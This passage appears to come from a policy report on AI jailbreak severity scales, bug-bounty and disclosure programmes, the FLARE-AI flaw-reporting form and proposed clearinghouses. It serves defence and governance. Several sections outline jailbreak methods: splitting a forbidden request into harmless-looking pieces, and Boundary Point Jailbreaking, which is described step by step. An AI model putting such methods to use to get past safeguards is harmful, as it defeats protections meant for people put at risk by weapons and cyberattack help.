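A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public. Publishing the technique raises its severity score, although neither the technique nor the model has changed. This supports an embargo while the developer works on a fix, and could support permanent secrecy, since variants may survive the fix.

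Because the scale scores public jailbreaks higher, a company that used it to set payments would pay a finder who reported privately less than one who had already posted the same jailbreak on X. Using the scale to decide what to fix first makes more sense, since attackers can already use a public jailbreak.

Anthropic's two criteria for a zero or full marks can also conflict. On the morning of 12 June, few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew about the "fix this code" technique, which suggests a zero. But any programmer might type those words without intending a jailbreak, which suggests full marks. Ease of rediscovery seems the better guide here, because other people can make the same ordinary request even if the reporter keeps quiet.

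### CNAS's axes

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic outlined its criteria.

| CNAS axis | Range | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt, many prompts in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | A single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task by an AI agent | None, though ease of weaponization overlaps |
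| Unlocks | From minor or already available abilities to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | From one sophisticated team to a prompt published openly | Discoverability |

The main addition is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in agent tasks. Someone planning an intrusion would care about this because an agent can carry out many steps by itself. Depth would appear on the CJS scale only indirectly, as less work for the attacker.

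CNAS also separates publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Anyone can paste a prompt, but applying a described technique still takes some work. CNAS doesn't assign numbers to its axes or explain how to combine them, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about the overall severity.

The bigger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the grading. CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. Depending on the grade, the response could range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. Testing variants would catch techniques that look harmless because their finders tried only easy targets. But a developer might hesitate to send a report to a grader that can also cut off access to its product, especially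 after June.

### Developers grade their own models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading their own models with hidden rubrics. They add that one developer might have little interest in a finding that another puts in its top category. They want each company to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to check a submission against it. Finders could appeal to an independent expert, and a company would need approval from its leadership to overrule that expert. Published statistics would also include the overrides, so that a company that often marked findings down would look bad.

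The CJS draft meets part of this request for cybersecurity. A finder can now work out roughly what score a jailbreak deserves and challenge the score Anthropic gives it. But the draft doesn't provide an appeal, and its rule against lowering the final level doesn't stop a developer from choosing low scores for the individual axes. The obvious axis to score low is capability gain, since a zero there ends the scoring. Under the draft, a developer could run its own comparison, as Anthropic did in June, and reach CJS-0 by finding one weaker model that completed the task once.

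Rubrics for biology jailbreaks don't have to be secret either. 0DIN tells researchers broadly which kinds of information it looks for in a jailbreak about anthrax, and accepts answers that score at least 70%. Researchers can test an answer on its site before submitting. This kind of scoring checks whether the right topics and numbers appear, so it may reward an answer that looks complete but is wrong. A published checklist makes such an answer easier to write, but it also lets finders see why a submission failed.

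### The open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks alongside the draft scale. The security researcher Chema Alonso welcomed both in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). He describes the scale as Anthropic's way of measuring what people report to the programme. He calls the programme a bug bounty, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave it doesn't pay. Almost all of its terms differ from those of Anthropic's biology bounty.

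| | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Biology jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Accepted applicants |
| Payment | None | Up to $35,000 |
| NDA | None | Required |
| Publishing the jailbreak | Allowed once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's permission, even after a fix |
| Telling other affected developers | Explicitly allowed | No explicit permission |
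| Scoring rubric | Public draft | Unpublished |

The public rubric is more useful because there is no NDA. If Anthropic scores a cyber jailbreak as CJS-0 and the finder disagrees, the finder can eventually publish the evidence and let others judge.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The government had suspended Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic urgently needed to show it could handle them credibly. Nothing comparable had happened with biology. They would like Anthropic to open a similar channel for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and other developers to copy it.

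The timing fits their explanation, since the programme opened when Fable 5 returned, but there are other possible reasons for the difference. Security researchers already have established disclosure practices and might have ignored a programme that required silence. Leaked attack code also becomes less useful as people install patches, whereas a leaked method for making a pathogen may stay useful for decades. With one company and two programmes to compare, it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

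The open programme also covers only one kind of harm on one model, and people who could sell a working cyber jailbreak elsewhere have no financial reason to use the programme.

### Objections from security practice

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) supports the idea of a severity scale. It cites a proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If developers can't eliminate jailbreaks, they need a way to decide which ones to deal with first. The proof does not establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they could do.

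Its main warning comes from the history of CVSS. Organisations used the CVSS score to decide which software to patch first, although the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a vulnerability or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced patching rules based on CVSS with a method that takes exploitation and internet exposure into account.

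The four CJS axes leave out some facts about how people use the model. The same jailbreak could make a shop's customer service chatbot say something foolish, or make an agent damage the systems that run a company's website. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft wants people to judge an incident by its consequences, not by the jailbreak technique alone.

A developer can reasonably reply that it doesn't know what every customer has connected to its model. It can rate the technique, and each customer can then work out what the technique would do in its own systems. CVSS was meant to work this way, but Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do this assessment, as most didn't with CVSS. There is also a risk that governments will automatically require a model to be withdrawn when a jailbreak is rated CJS-3.

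Alonso likes the scale for a more modest reason. Many jailbreak papers measure success only by how many prompts from a standard list get past a model's refusals. Researchers who also gave a CJS score would have to explain whether the answers would help an attacker.

The scale is also limited to cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it but want developers to agree on scales for other catastrophic risks. That will probably be harder. In cybersecurity, a tester can run an exploit to see whether it works, then give other tools the same task for comparison. Checking a protocol for growing a pathogen takes a laboratory and an expert, and may be too dangerous to do at all. The baseline is also less clear, because it depends on what a determined amateur could learn from books and journals.

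Another question is who should control the standard. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accused the company of trying to set rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber thinks a scale that belongs to the companies it grades will lack credibility, and fears that each developer and regulator will otherwise invent its own. It would prefer that the standard be run by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already working on the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which also covers flaws other than jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so the recommendation isn't neutral. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and government agencies, so AI companies would have a say there too.

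### The Frontier Model Forum's version, November 2026

In early November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic helped found, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It has nearly the same four axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one.

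The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well in a cyberattack as it would without safeguards. For Fable 5, that would presumably mean giving the user the abilities of Mythos 5. A jailbreak scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

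Here too, the baseline depends on what is already available. People can already pay someone on the black market to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, so a jailbreak that only helps with this scores zero for capability gain. It scores higher if the model makes the attack better than what is for sale. The Forum stresses that zero doesn't mean harmless, and it expects companies to handle such jailbreaks through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

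Both frameworks add the scores from each axis, so a point on one axis counts the same as a point on any other. This makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a similar amount, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. But the axes overlap, so the total may count the same fact twice. A jailbreak that needs no skill to use is also easier to find by accident, and once a jailbreak is well known, somebody usually writes a tool that makes it easy to use.

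Simply adding the Forum's scores could badly misjudge how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that gives attackers very little help but is broad, easy to use and public would score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3, or 10 out of 12. One that gives expert-level help against a single target, and only after costly work by specialists, would score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0, or 3. The Forum therefore uses capability gain to set a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score. The ceiling should limit the first jailbreak's score, and the floor should keep the second's from being too low. Anthropic can correct the second score by raising the level, but its rule against lowering a score would leave the first too high.

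The Forum also seems to treat secrecy differently. According to Tom's Hardware, a zero for ease of discovery means finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure. A simple trick would therefore not score zero just because its finder kept it secret. Publishing a technique would still raise its score to 3, since anyone could then look it up.

The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. Neither she nor Tom's Hardware names a company that has started using the framework to decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak or when to tell a government.

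## FLARE-AI: one report form sent to many recipients, mid-2026

On 1 July 2026, a group of academic and industry researchers released a demo of FLARE-AI, a web form designed to send one report of an AI flaw to every organisation it concerns. They also published its code. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated that without it, warning a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

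The idea for FLARE-AI goes back to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, where participants called for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. An overlapping group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* in 2025. Longpre and colleagues' 2026 paper on FLARE-AI cites it for its broad definition of a flaw and its argument that existing reporting schemes don't fit together.

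### Twelve reporting forms compared

Before designing their own form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 others. Four belong to developers, with one each from Anthropic and Google and two from OpenAI. CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA run general security forms, and 0DIN buys reports of flaws in any company's models. MITRE's ATLAS project collects attacks on AI systems. Three public databases also take reports: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database (AIID), which gathers cases from the news, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. The twelfth is a reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It isn't a public form yet, but some countries, including the Netherlands, use it internally.

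Longpre and colleagues also listed 29 kinds of information a report could contain, such as the date, the flaw's severity and the steps to reproduce it, and counted how many each form covers.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information, out of 29 | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic, security | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
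| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| OpenAI, content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

The longest form has more than seven times as many fields as the shortest, but the number of fields is a poor guide to how much information a form collects. OpenAI's security form covers 11 kinds of information in 7 fields, while AIID's covers 9 kinds in 19 fields, probably because one field can ask for several things.

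Three of the 12 schemes accept anonymous reports, nine have a way to make a reported flaw public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The eight include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's security programme. To qualify, they needed only a process for sharing reports and a coordinated disclosure policy, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors in practice. Anthropic is among the nine because of its security form, and its biology bounty still has an NDA.

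Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finding is already public or soon will be. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first. It also affects severity, because both jailbreak scales drafted in 2026 give a higher score to a technique that anyone can look up.

The forms also sort flaws in incompatible ways. AIID uses CSET's classification of harms, while the OECD and AIAAIC each wrote their own. Other forms classify flaws by the attacker's tactics or don't classify them at all. A program that counts reports of "psychological harm" in one database may not find the same label, or any label, in another.

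Longpre and colleagues chose the most discussed schemes, so their survey doesn't show what a typical AI company offers. The study of 264 vendors' policies covers that better. The survey also leaves out the public programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic opened later in 2026, because the researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026.

The field counts give a rough idea of how much work a shared form could save. Someone reporting one security flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would face 49 to 68 fields, 30 or 31 of them required. FLARE-AI requires six. But filling in 31 fields doesn't take a day, so most of the time in Zhu and her co-authors' estimate must come from finding the right forms, rewriting the description for each one, and contacting more organisations than these four.

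### What 49 experts asked for

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 people from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI companies, including two each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and Meta. The rest came from incident databases, bounty platforms, child safety groups, policy organisations and coordinators such as CERT/CC. Each person answered some of six sets of questions about topics such as which fields to require and how recipients wanted reports delivered.

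People who find flaws said that a long form with many compulsory questions would put them off, but those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem and send it to the right team. Developers asked for the user's country, partly because of duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, and for a way to identify the exact conversation in which the flaw appeared.

Longpre and colleagues dealt with this by making most of the questions optional. Answers to the first questions determine which later ones appear, so someone reporting a biased output doesn't have to explain what an attacker would need. Once the reporter names a product, the form displays the policies that apply to it, which helps an outsider identify the rule that the behaviour breaks.

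The form's heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations", because reporters might have read the original as an admission that they had broken the rules themselves. Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to any one person but a lot of harm across millions, so the form now has separate ratings for individual and societal severity. An early version required contact details, which are now optional.

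Security researchers also warned that many reports differing by a few words in the prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meaning. The paper's summary of design changes doesn't include such software, although Google has given the difficulty of spotting duplicates as a reason for not paying for jailbreaks.

Many of the organisations consulted, including CERT/CC, Google, Stanford and MIT, also have staff among the paper's authors. Their advice is useful, but their involvement is weak evidence that organisations outside the project will adopt the form. The consultation was mainly North American and European, as the paper acknowledges. None of the 49 people consulted worked for a Chinese developer, xAI or Mistral, although CERT/CC's 2025 notice on two jailbreaks covered products from DeepSeek, Mistral and X.

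### From three questions to a file

A report goes through eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers can combine in four ways, which correspond to the four types of report that FLARE-AI produces.

| | Nobody would need bad intent | Someone with bad intent could use it |
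|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | Hazard report | Vulnerability report |
| Harm has occurred | Real-world incident report | Security incident report |

This way, reporters don't need to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability. The second question is hard to answer because someone with bad intent could find a use for almost any flaw.

The next step covers contact details and the affected system, and later steps cover what happened, who could be harmed, and how to reproduce the flaw. The six core fields are a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier needn't be a name. One passage of the appendix puts the required minimum at six to eight fields, presumably because some answers make another field compulsory.

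FLARE-AI lists flaws and harms separately, which makes sense because one flaw can cause several harms. The flaw list draws on the Top 10 lists of AI risks from OWASP, the security non-profit, and so leans towards problems such as prompt injection. The harm list comes from AIAAIC and includes physical, psychological, economic, environmental and reputational harm. A reporter who picks "psychological" then sees narrower options, such as harassment. Many of the questions also accept free text if no option fits.

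The result is a file in JSON-LD format. JSON stores data as labelled values, such as "severity: high". JSON-LD links each label to a shared definition, so that different organisations' programs interpret it the same way. FLARE-AI takes general labels, such as the one for the author's name, from a public vocabulary that many websites use, and defines its own labels for AI. Software can convert the file into the format that CERT/CC, AVID or another recipient uses.

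Reports in a standard format can still contain errors. The paper includes a sample report about someone who extracted part of a commercial model's parameters through OpenAI's API. The system field names GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the text describes parameters from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The sample also records that real-world harm has occurred, although the reporter found the flaw through testing and describes no victim. A database that sorted by these fields would file the report as a real-world incident involving GPT-3.5 Turbo. The sample is only an illustration, but a real reporter could easily fill in the form the same way.

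Converting a file can't supply missing answers either. CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields and CISA's has at least 18, so a FLARE-AI report with only the six core answers will leave some required fields blank. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to write back with questions. Those questions may go unanswered if the reporter is anonymous.

In the last step, the reporter downloads the file and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients based on the report, and the reporter can change the selection. By default, the server stores nothing. The reporter can also email the file themselves, without FLARE-AI passing it to anyone.

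People who don't want to use the form can consult a page listing 15 reporting schemes, with advice on when to use each. This list may be one of the more useful parts of the site, since many AI researchers didn't know some of these schemes existed.

### Why the third question stops the report

More evidence improves most flaw reports, but in many places possessing or sending images of child sexual abuse is a crime whatever the person's reason. A researcher who attached such an image as proof of a model's output could commit an offence, and a form that forwarded the report to six organisations would send the image to all of them. Image and video generators are especially prone to producing this material.

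A "yes" to the third question therefore stops the normal submission, and FLARE-AI directs the reporter to specialist authorities, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. According to the survey, AIID is the only one of the other 12 schemes that gives guidance on this subject, though Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

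Child safety organisations recommended also showing the guidance when someone chooses a related category, such as harm to children, because reporters may not think of their case as sexual. Longpre and colleagues adopted this. The organisations also suggested accepting a second report in which the reporter names the model and says there is a problem, without including prompts or images. FLARE-AI's block appears to rule that out, so a developer would have to learn from the authorities, or from the reporter directly, that its model produces such material.

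### An invented report, filled in

Suppose two invented companies, Aster and Birch, each sell an assistant with a no-spoilers setting, meant to keep it from revealing how a film ends. Dana, a student, finds that she can get both assistants to reveal the ending by asking for the plot as an alphabetical list of sentences. She tries 20 films on each. Aster's assistant gives away 17 endings and Birch's 9.

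Dana answers "no" to the question about harm because a spoiled film is too minor to count. She is less sure about the second question, but answers "yes" because the same trick might get past a filter that matters more than one for film endings. She answers "no" to the third. FLARE-AI treats her report as a vulnerability report and shows her questions about how someone could exploit the flaw.

| Field | Dana's entry | Status |
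|---|---|---|
| Reporter | An email address | Core, though contact details are optional |
| Systems | Aster Chat 3 on the web; Birch Assistant 2 in the phone app | Core |
| Type of flaw | Instruction that bypasses a safeguard | Core |
| Description | An alphabetical list of plot sentences reveals the ending with the no-spoilers setting on | Core |
| Impact | Psychological, as the nearest heading | Core |
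| Time | 6 July 2026, 14:00 | Core |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact prompt and the 20 film titles | Optional |
| Statistical evidence | Aster 17 of 20, Birch 9 of 20 | Optional |
| Potential policy violation | Each company's help page on the setting | Optional |
| Public disclosure | Not yet public; plans to publish within 30 days | Optional |

The paper's routing rules match each recipient to something in the report. Dana's list would probably look like this:

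| Recipient | Selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aster and Birch | Yes | Dana named their products |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Somebody could exploit the flaw, and it affects two vendors |
| AVID | Yes | It collects flaws in AI systems, including ones that have done no harm yet |
| AIID | No | The rules send incident databases harms that have already happened |
| NCMEC | No | It handles only child abuse material |

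If Dana had answered "no" to the second question, she would have filed a hazard report, and CERT/CC might not have been on the list. She could have added it herself, but only if she knew what CERT/CC does, and many AI researchers don't. Whether a coordinator hears about a flaw in two companies' products can therefore depend on one debatable answer.

Covering two companies in one report causes another difficulty. The paper's sample file has a list of affected systems but only one value for severity and one for how common the flaw is. Dana's two success rates, 85% and 45%, would have to go into a text box, where software can't easily compare them. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that it was unclear how to report a flaw in several models, and the summary of design changes includes no fix for this.

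Aster and Birch might also learn how badly each other's filters performed. The paper describes giving incident databases less detail than developers, but it doesn't describe removing one developer's results from another's copy. This matters little for film endings, but with a biology jailbreak, a company might complain that FLARE-AI had given its competitor a working attack.

Dana's plan to publish within 30 days is only a statement of intent. The form does not commit Aster or Birch to that date, or require Dana to wait if they need longer. She would still need CERT/CC's help or a good deal of correspondence to get an agreed embargo.

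### What the trials tested

The evidence that FLARE-AI works comes mainly from trial sessions during the consultation, in which security researchers used a prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. They found some of the terminology ambiguous. Fields about the model's technical details needed an "unknown" option so that people wouldn't have to guess, and file uploads needed a space to explain what each file showed. Longpre and colleagues then changed the form.

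These sessions were a sensible way to find faults in a prototype. The paper doesn't give the number of sessions, how long a report took, or how many people gave up. No comparison group filled in the existing forms, so the sessions can't show that FLARE-AI is faster. Participants were reporting flaws they already knew about, which probably made the task easier than it would be for someone who had just seen a chatbot do something strange.

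Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effects on reporting rates, triage speed and coordination to future research. Reporting rates would be the easiest to measure if recipients recorded which reports came from FLARE-AI. Researchers could test triage speed by giving staff at one company a mix of FLARE-AI files and ordinary emails about comparable flaws, and timing how long they took to reproduce each flaw.

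Faster fixes would be the best evidence but the hardest to collect, because developers rarely say when they have blocked a jailbreak, and a form that stores nothing can't be used to follow up. The appendix describes a way for recipients to send status updates back to reporters, but somebody would have to keep at least a record of which report belongs to whom. Longpre and colleagues don't explain how they would reconcile that record with a promise to store nothing.

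FLARE-AI does not store reports, which also limits what the public can learn. It has no public page of reports and does not publish flaws itself, so any statistics would have to come from the databases and coordinators that receive its files. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, compared FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that, unlike FLARE-AI, shows live counts of users reporting service failures.

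### Risks of sending one report to many places

Longpre and colleagues warn, among other risks, that a system that gathers descriptions of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still holds a copy. If each of eight recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% (1 − 0.98^8). The 2% is invented, and CERT/CC is probably less likely to leak a report than a small company's shared inbox. The risk doesn't matter for film endings, but someone with a serious jailbreak might prefer to tell CERT/CC alone and let it contact the other recipients.

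The paper also names abuse of the delivery system as a risk. Filling in eight forms is tedious, which deters people with nothing useful to report. With FLARE-AI, someone could send a false or machine-written report to eight organisations by filling in one form. If each needed half an hour to reject it, a few minutes of typing would take up four hours of other people's time. Anonymity makes it harder to block repeat offenders. The paper calls for proper access controls but doesn't describe how FLARE-AI would stop someone determined to abuse it. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias contest in 2021, also told Knight that such schemes struggle with floods of reports, many of them not serious.

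Large companies can build software to read FLARE-AI's files, while small ones may have to open them by hand. The developers with the fewest safety staff could therefore benefit least, although a small company with no reporting channel would gain one at almost no cost. Choosing the categories also involves judging which behaviour is unacceptable, and others may disagree with those judgements.

FLARE-AI doesn't give researchers legal protection. Someone who tests another company's model without permission takes the same legal risk whichever form they use, and sending the report to many recipients gives more people evidence of the testing. Using FLARE-AI also doesn't fulfill legal reporting duties. Longpre and colleagues say it doesn't format submissions for regulators such as the EU AI Office.

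### Who receives the reports

The paper says that reporters can choose from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, and that several organisations have committed to connecting. But Zhu and colleagues explained that FLARE-AI, as released in July, could deliver reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, which they did not name. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. The researchers were still building the remaining connections.

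Carnegie Mellon University names one recipient connected to FLARE-AI, the VINCE platform, which CERT/CC uses to handle software vulnerabilities. Greg Strom, a software engineer at the university, built the connection. Staff at CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review each incoming report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and issue a CVE identifier.

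CERT/CC had published notices on chatbot jailbreaks in 2025, so the university's claim that the AI community had until now lacked a formal pathway for this is too strong. FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, with six required fields instead of 13 and no need to know about CERT/CC beforehand. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute and advised the project, pointed out that someone who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors share it. If CERT/CC takes the case, it can make that check. A jailbreak that extracts dangerous knowledge may not qualify for a CVE identifier, though.

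If Dana had filed her report in July, CERT/CC could have received it directly, while Aster and Birch would probably have had to wait for CERT/CC or Dana to send it to them. Developers took part in the design, and the paper lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators, but neither the release post nor the university's article says that any of them accepts FLARE-AI reports. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. They think pressure from regulators and fear of lawsuits will give companies more reason to do so. But fear of lawsuits might also make a company reluctant to open another channel for reports that could be used as evidence against it.

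None of the release post, the university's article and Knight's article gives the number of reports filed. All three appeared within weeks of the release, too soon for a useful figure. Early results might appear in CERT/CC's notices, if the notices credit FLARE-AI as the source of a report.

Chowdhury's other concern was that a reporting scheme needs credible, authoritative organisations behind it. CERT/CC provides some of that authority, and Congress could provide more. The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it in the House on 18 June. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists common definitions, technical standards and a national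 database among the bill's aims. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, according to Knight. A national database would provide the lasting public record that FLARE-AI lacks, but developers could decline to take part because the programme would be voluntary.

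## Proposals for a shared clearinghouse and for publishing after a fix, since June 2026

In July 2026 the anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a technique that he said worked on all the leading AI models. He did not publish it, so outsiders can't test it, and no developer or independent tester appears to have confirmed the claim publicly. It is unclear whether he gave the details to any of the developers.

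An earlier claim of his was also hard to settle, although there were screenshots to examine. Less than 48 hours after Claude Fable 5 came out in June, he posted on X that he had got past its safeguards, as Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reported. He said the most effective method was to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces that each passed the filters, then reassemble the original request. Anthropic replied that the posts did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which draws on SecurityWeek's reporting.

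Pliny began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to a Time article that Infobae cites. He has since worked with OpenAI on its safeguards, so he presumably knows someone there who would read a report. But if a technique works on every leading model, someone at every leading developer needs to read his report, because a company can't block the technique unless he has explained how it works.

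A clearinghouse, meaning a shared body that would receive, grade and distribute reports for all developers, is meant for this situation.

### One body for every developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave published the most detailed plan on 3 August. They consider the matter urgent, citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attack planning.

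The near-term half of the plan consists of changes each developer could make alone. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. The time limit would prevent a company from keeping a finder silent by never declaring the flaw fixed. Developers would also publish a grading rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals. They would accept reports all year on both cyberattacks and weapons, whereas most current rounds last a month or two and cover one product. They would routinely share jailbreak data, as makers of self-driving cars share crash data, and say how much they use the Frontier Model Forum's existing agreement.

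The medium-term half of the proposal is the clearinghouse. A finder would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check and under one of the narrower NDAs. Staff would grade it against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether the dangerous answers were real. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, under a limited embargo. During the embargo, it could help developers share defences, for instance by hosting example prompts that they could all use to train their classifiers. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund the developers pay into, and release statistics on how often and how badly people broke each model and how long the fixes took.

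A shared clearinghouse would remove most of the work that now falls on someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. It would also simplify payment. If a jailbreak worked on five companies' models and the clearinghouse paid $50,000, the top reward in OpenAI's biology programme, each company's share would be $10,000. The finder would no longer have to choose one company to sell to and leave the other four uninformed.

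The identity check is a problem for someone like Pliny, who has stayed anonymous for years. A body that pays for weapons jailbreaks should know whom it is paying. But CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports, and if a clearinghouse didn't, some of the most capable finders would post on X instead. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying for them, though that option isn't in the plan.

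Funding is harder to get right. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the body to warn "all affected labs" and to draw its bounties from "participating labs". If the two groups differ, a company could decline to pay and still receive the warnings. Warning only the participating labs would leave people who use other companies' models exposed. Developers would also be paying the people who grade them. A fixed annual fee would make this less awkward than a charge for each serious jailbreak, which would give companies a reason to argue for lower grades.

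### A process run by US agencies

CNAS had proposed a different plan on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce and grade jailbreaks, and would also receive the reports, share the information within the US government and authorise publication.

CNAS also wants the agencies to meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because the balance can shift quickly. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's testers had found nothing, the UK's AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which builds a jailbreak using only a model's refusals and answers.

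That method starts with a large batch of forbidden prompts, all of which the model refuses. A refusal doesn't show how close the attempt came, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. The attacker scrambles the text with random distortions until some versions get through, and uses the share that succeed as a score. The attacker then looks for added text that raises the score, reduces the distortion a little, and repeats. By the end, the forbidden prompts are readable again and the added text gets them past the safeguards. It often works on prompts outside the original batch too.

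CNAS points out that if a jailbreak enabled many more people to attack some kind of computer system, the government could help the operators of those systems strengthen their defences. This would help even if the jailbreak could never be fully blocked, and it is an advantage of a government process that no private body could offer.

CNAS's plan is about two pages long and doesn't mention payment for finders, a deadline for publication, or protection for someone who publishes without authorisation. It also doesn't specify whether a foreign company would hear about a flaw in its own model. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and an agency that wanted to exploit a rival country's AI system might prefer that nobody repaired it.

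MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, limits what it publishes about jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with known kinds of jailbreak. They report the results but withhold the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence under controlled conditions. MLCommons consults industry partners and other interested parties before releasing anything.

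| | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | CNAS | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An independent third party | CAISI and the NSA | MLCommons |
| Who hears first | All affected developers and relevant government agencies, together | The two agencies, then the rest of the US government | Industry partners and other parties it consults |
| Who pays finders | Participating developers | Not specified | Nobody, since it is a benchmark of known techniques |
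| Who decides on publication | The third party, through a limited embargo | CAISI and the NSA | MLCommons, after consultation |
| What stays secret | Full prompts and harmful answers | Left to the agencies | Prompts, templates, code and settings |

### The executive order's clearinghouse handles software

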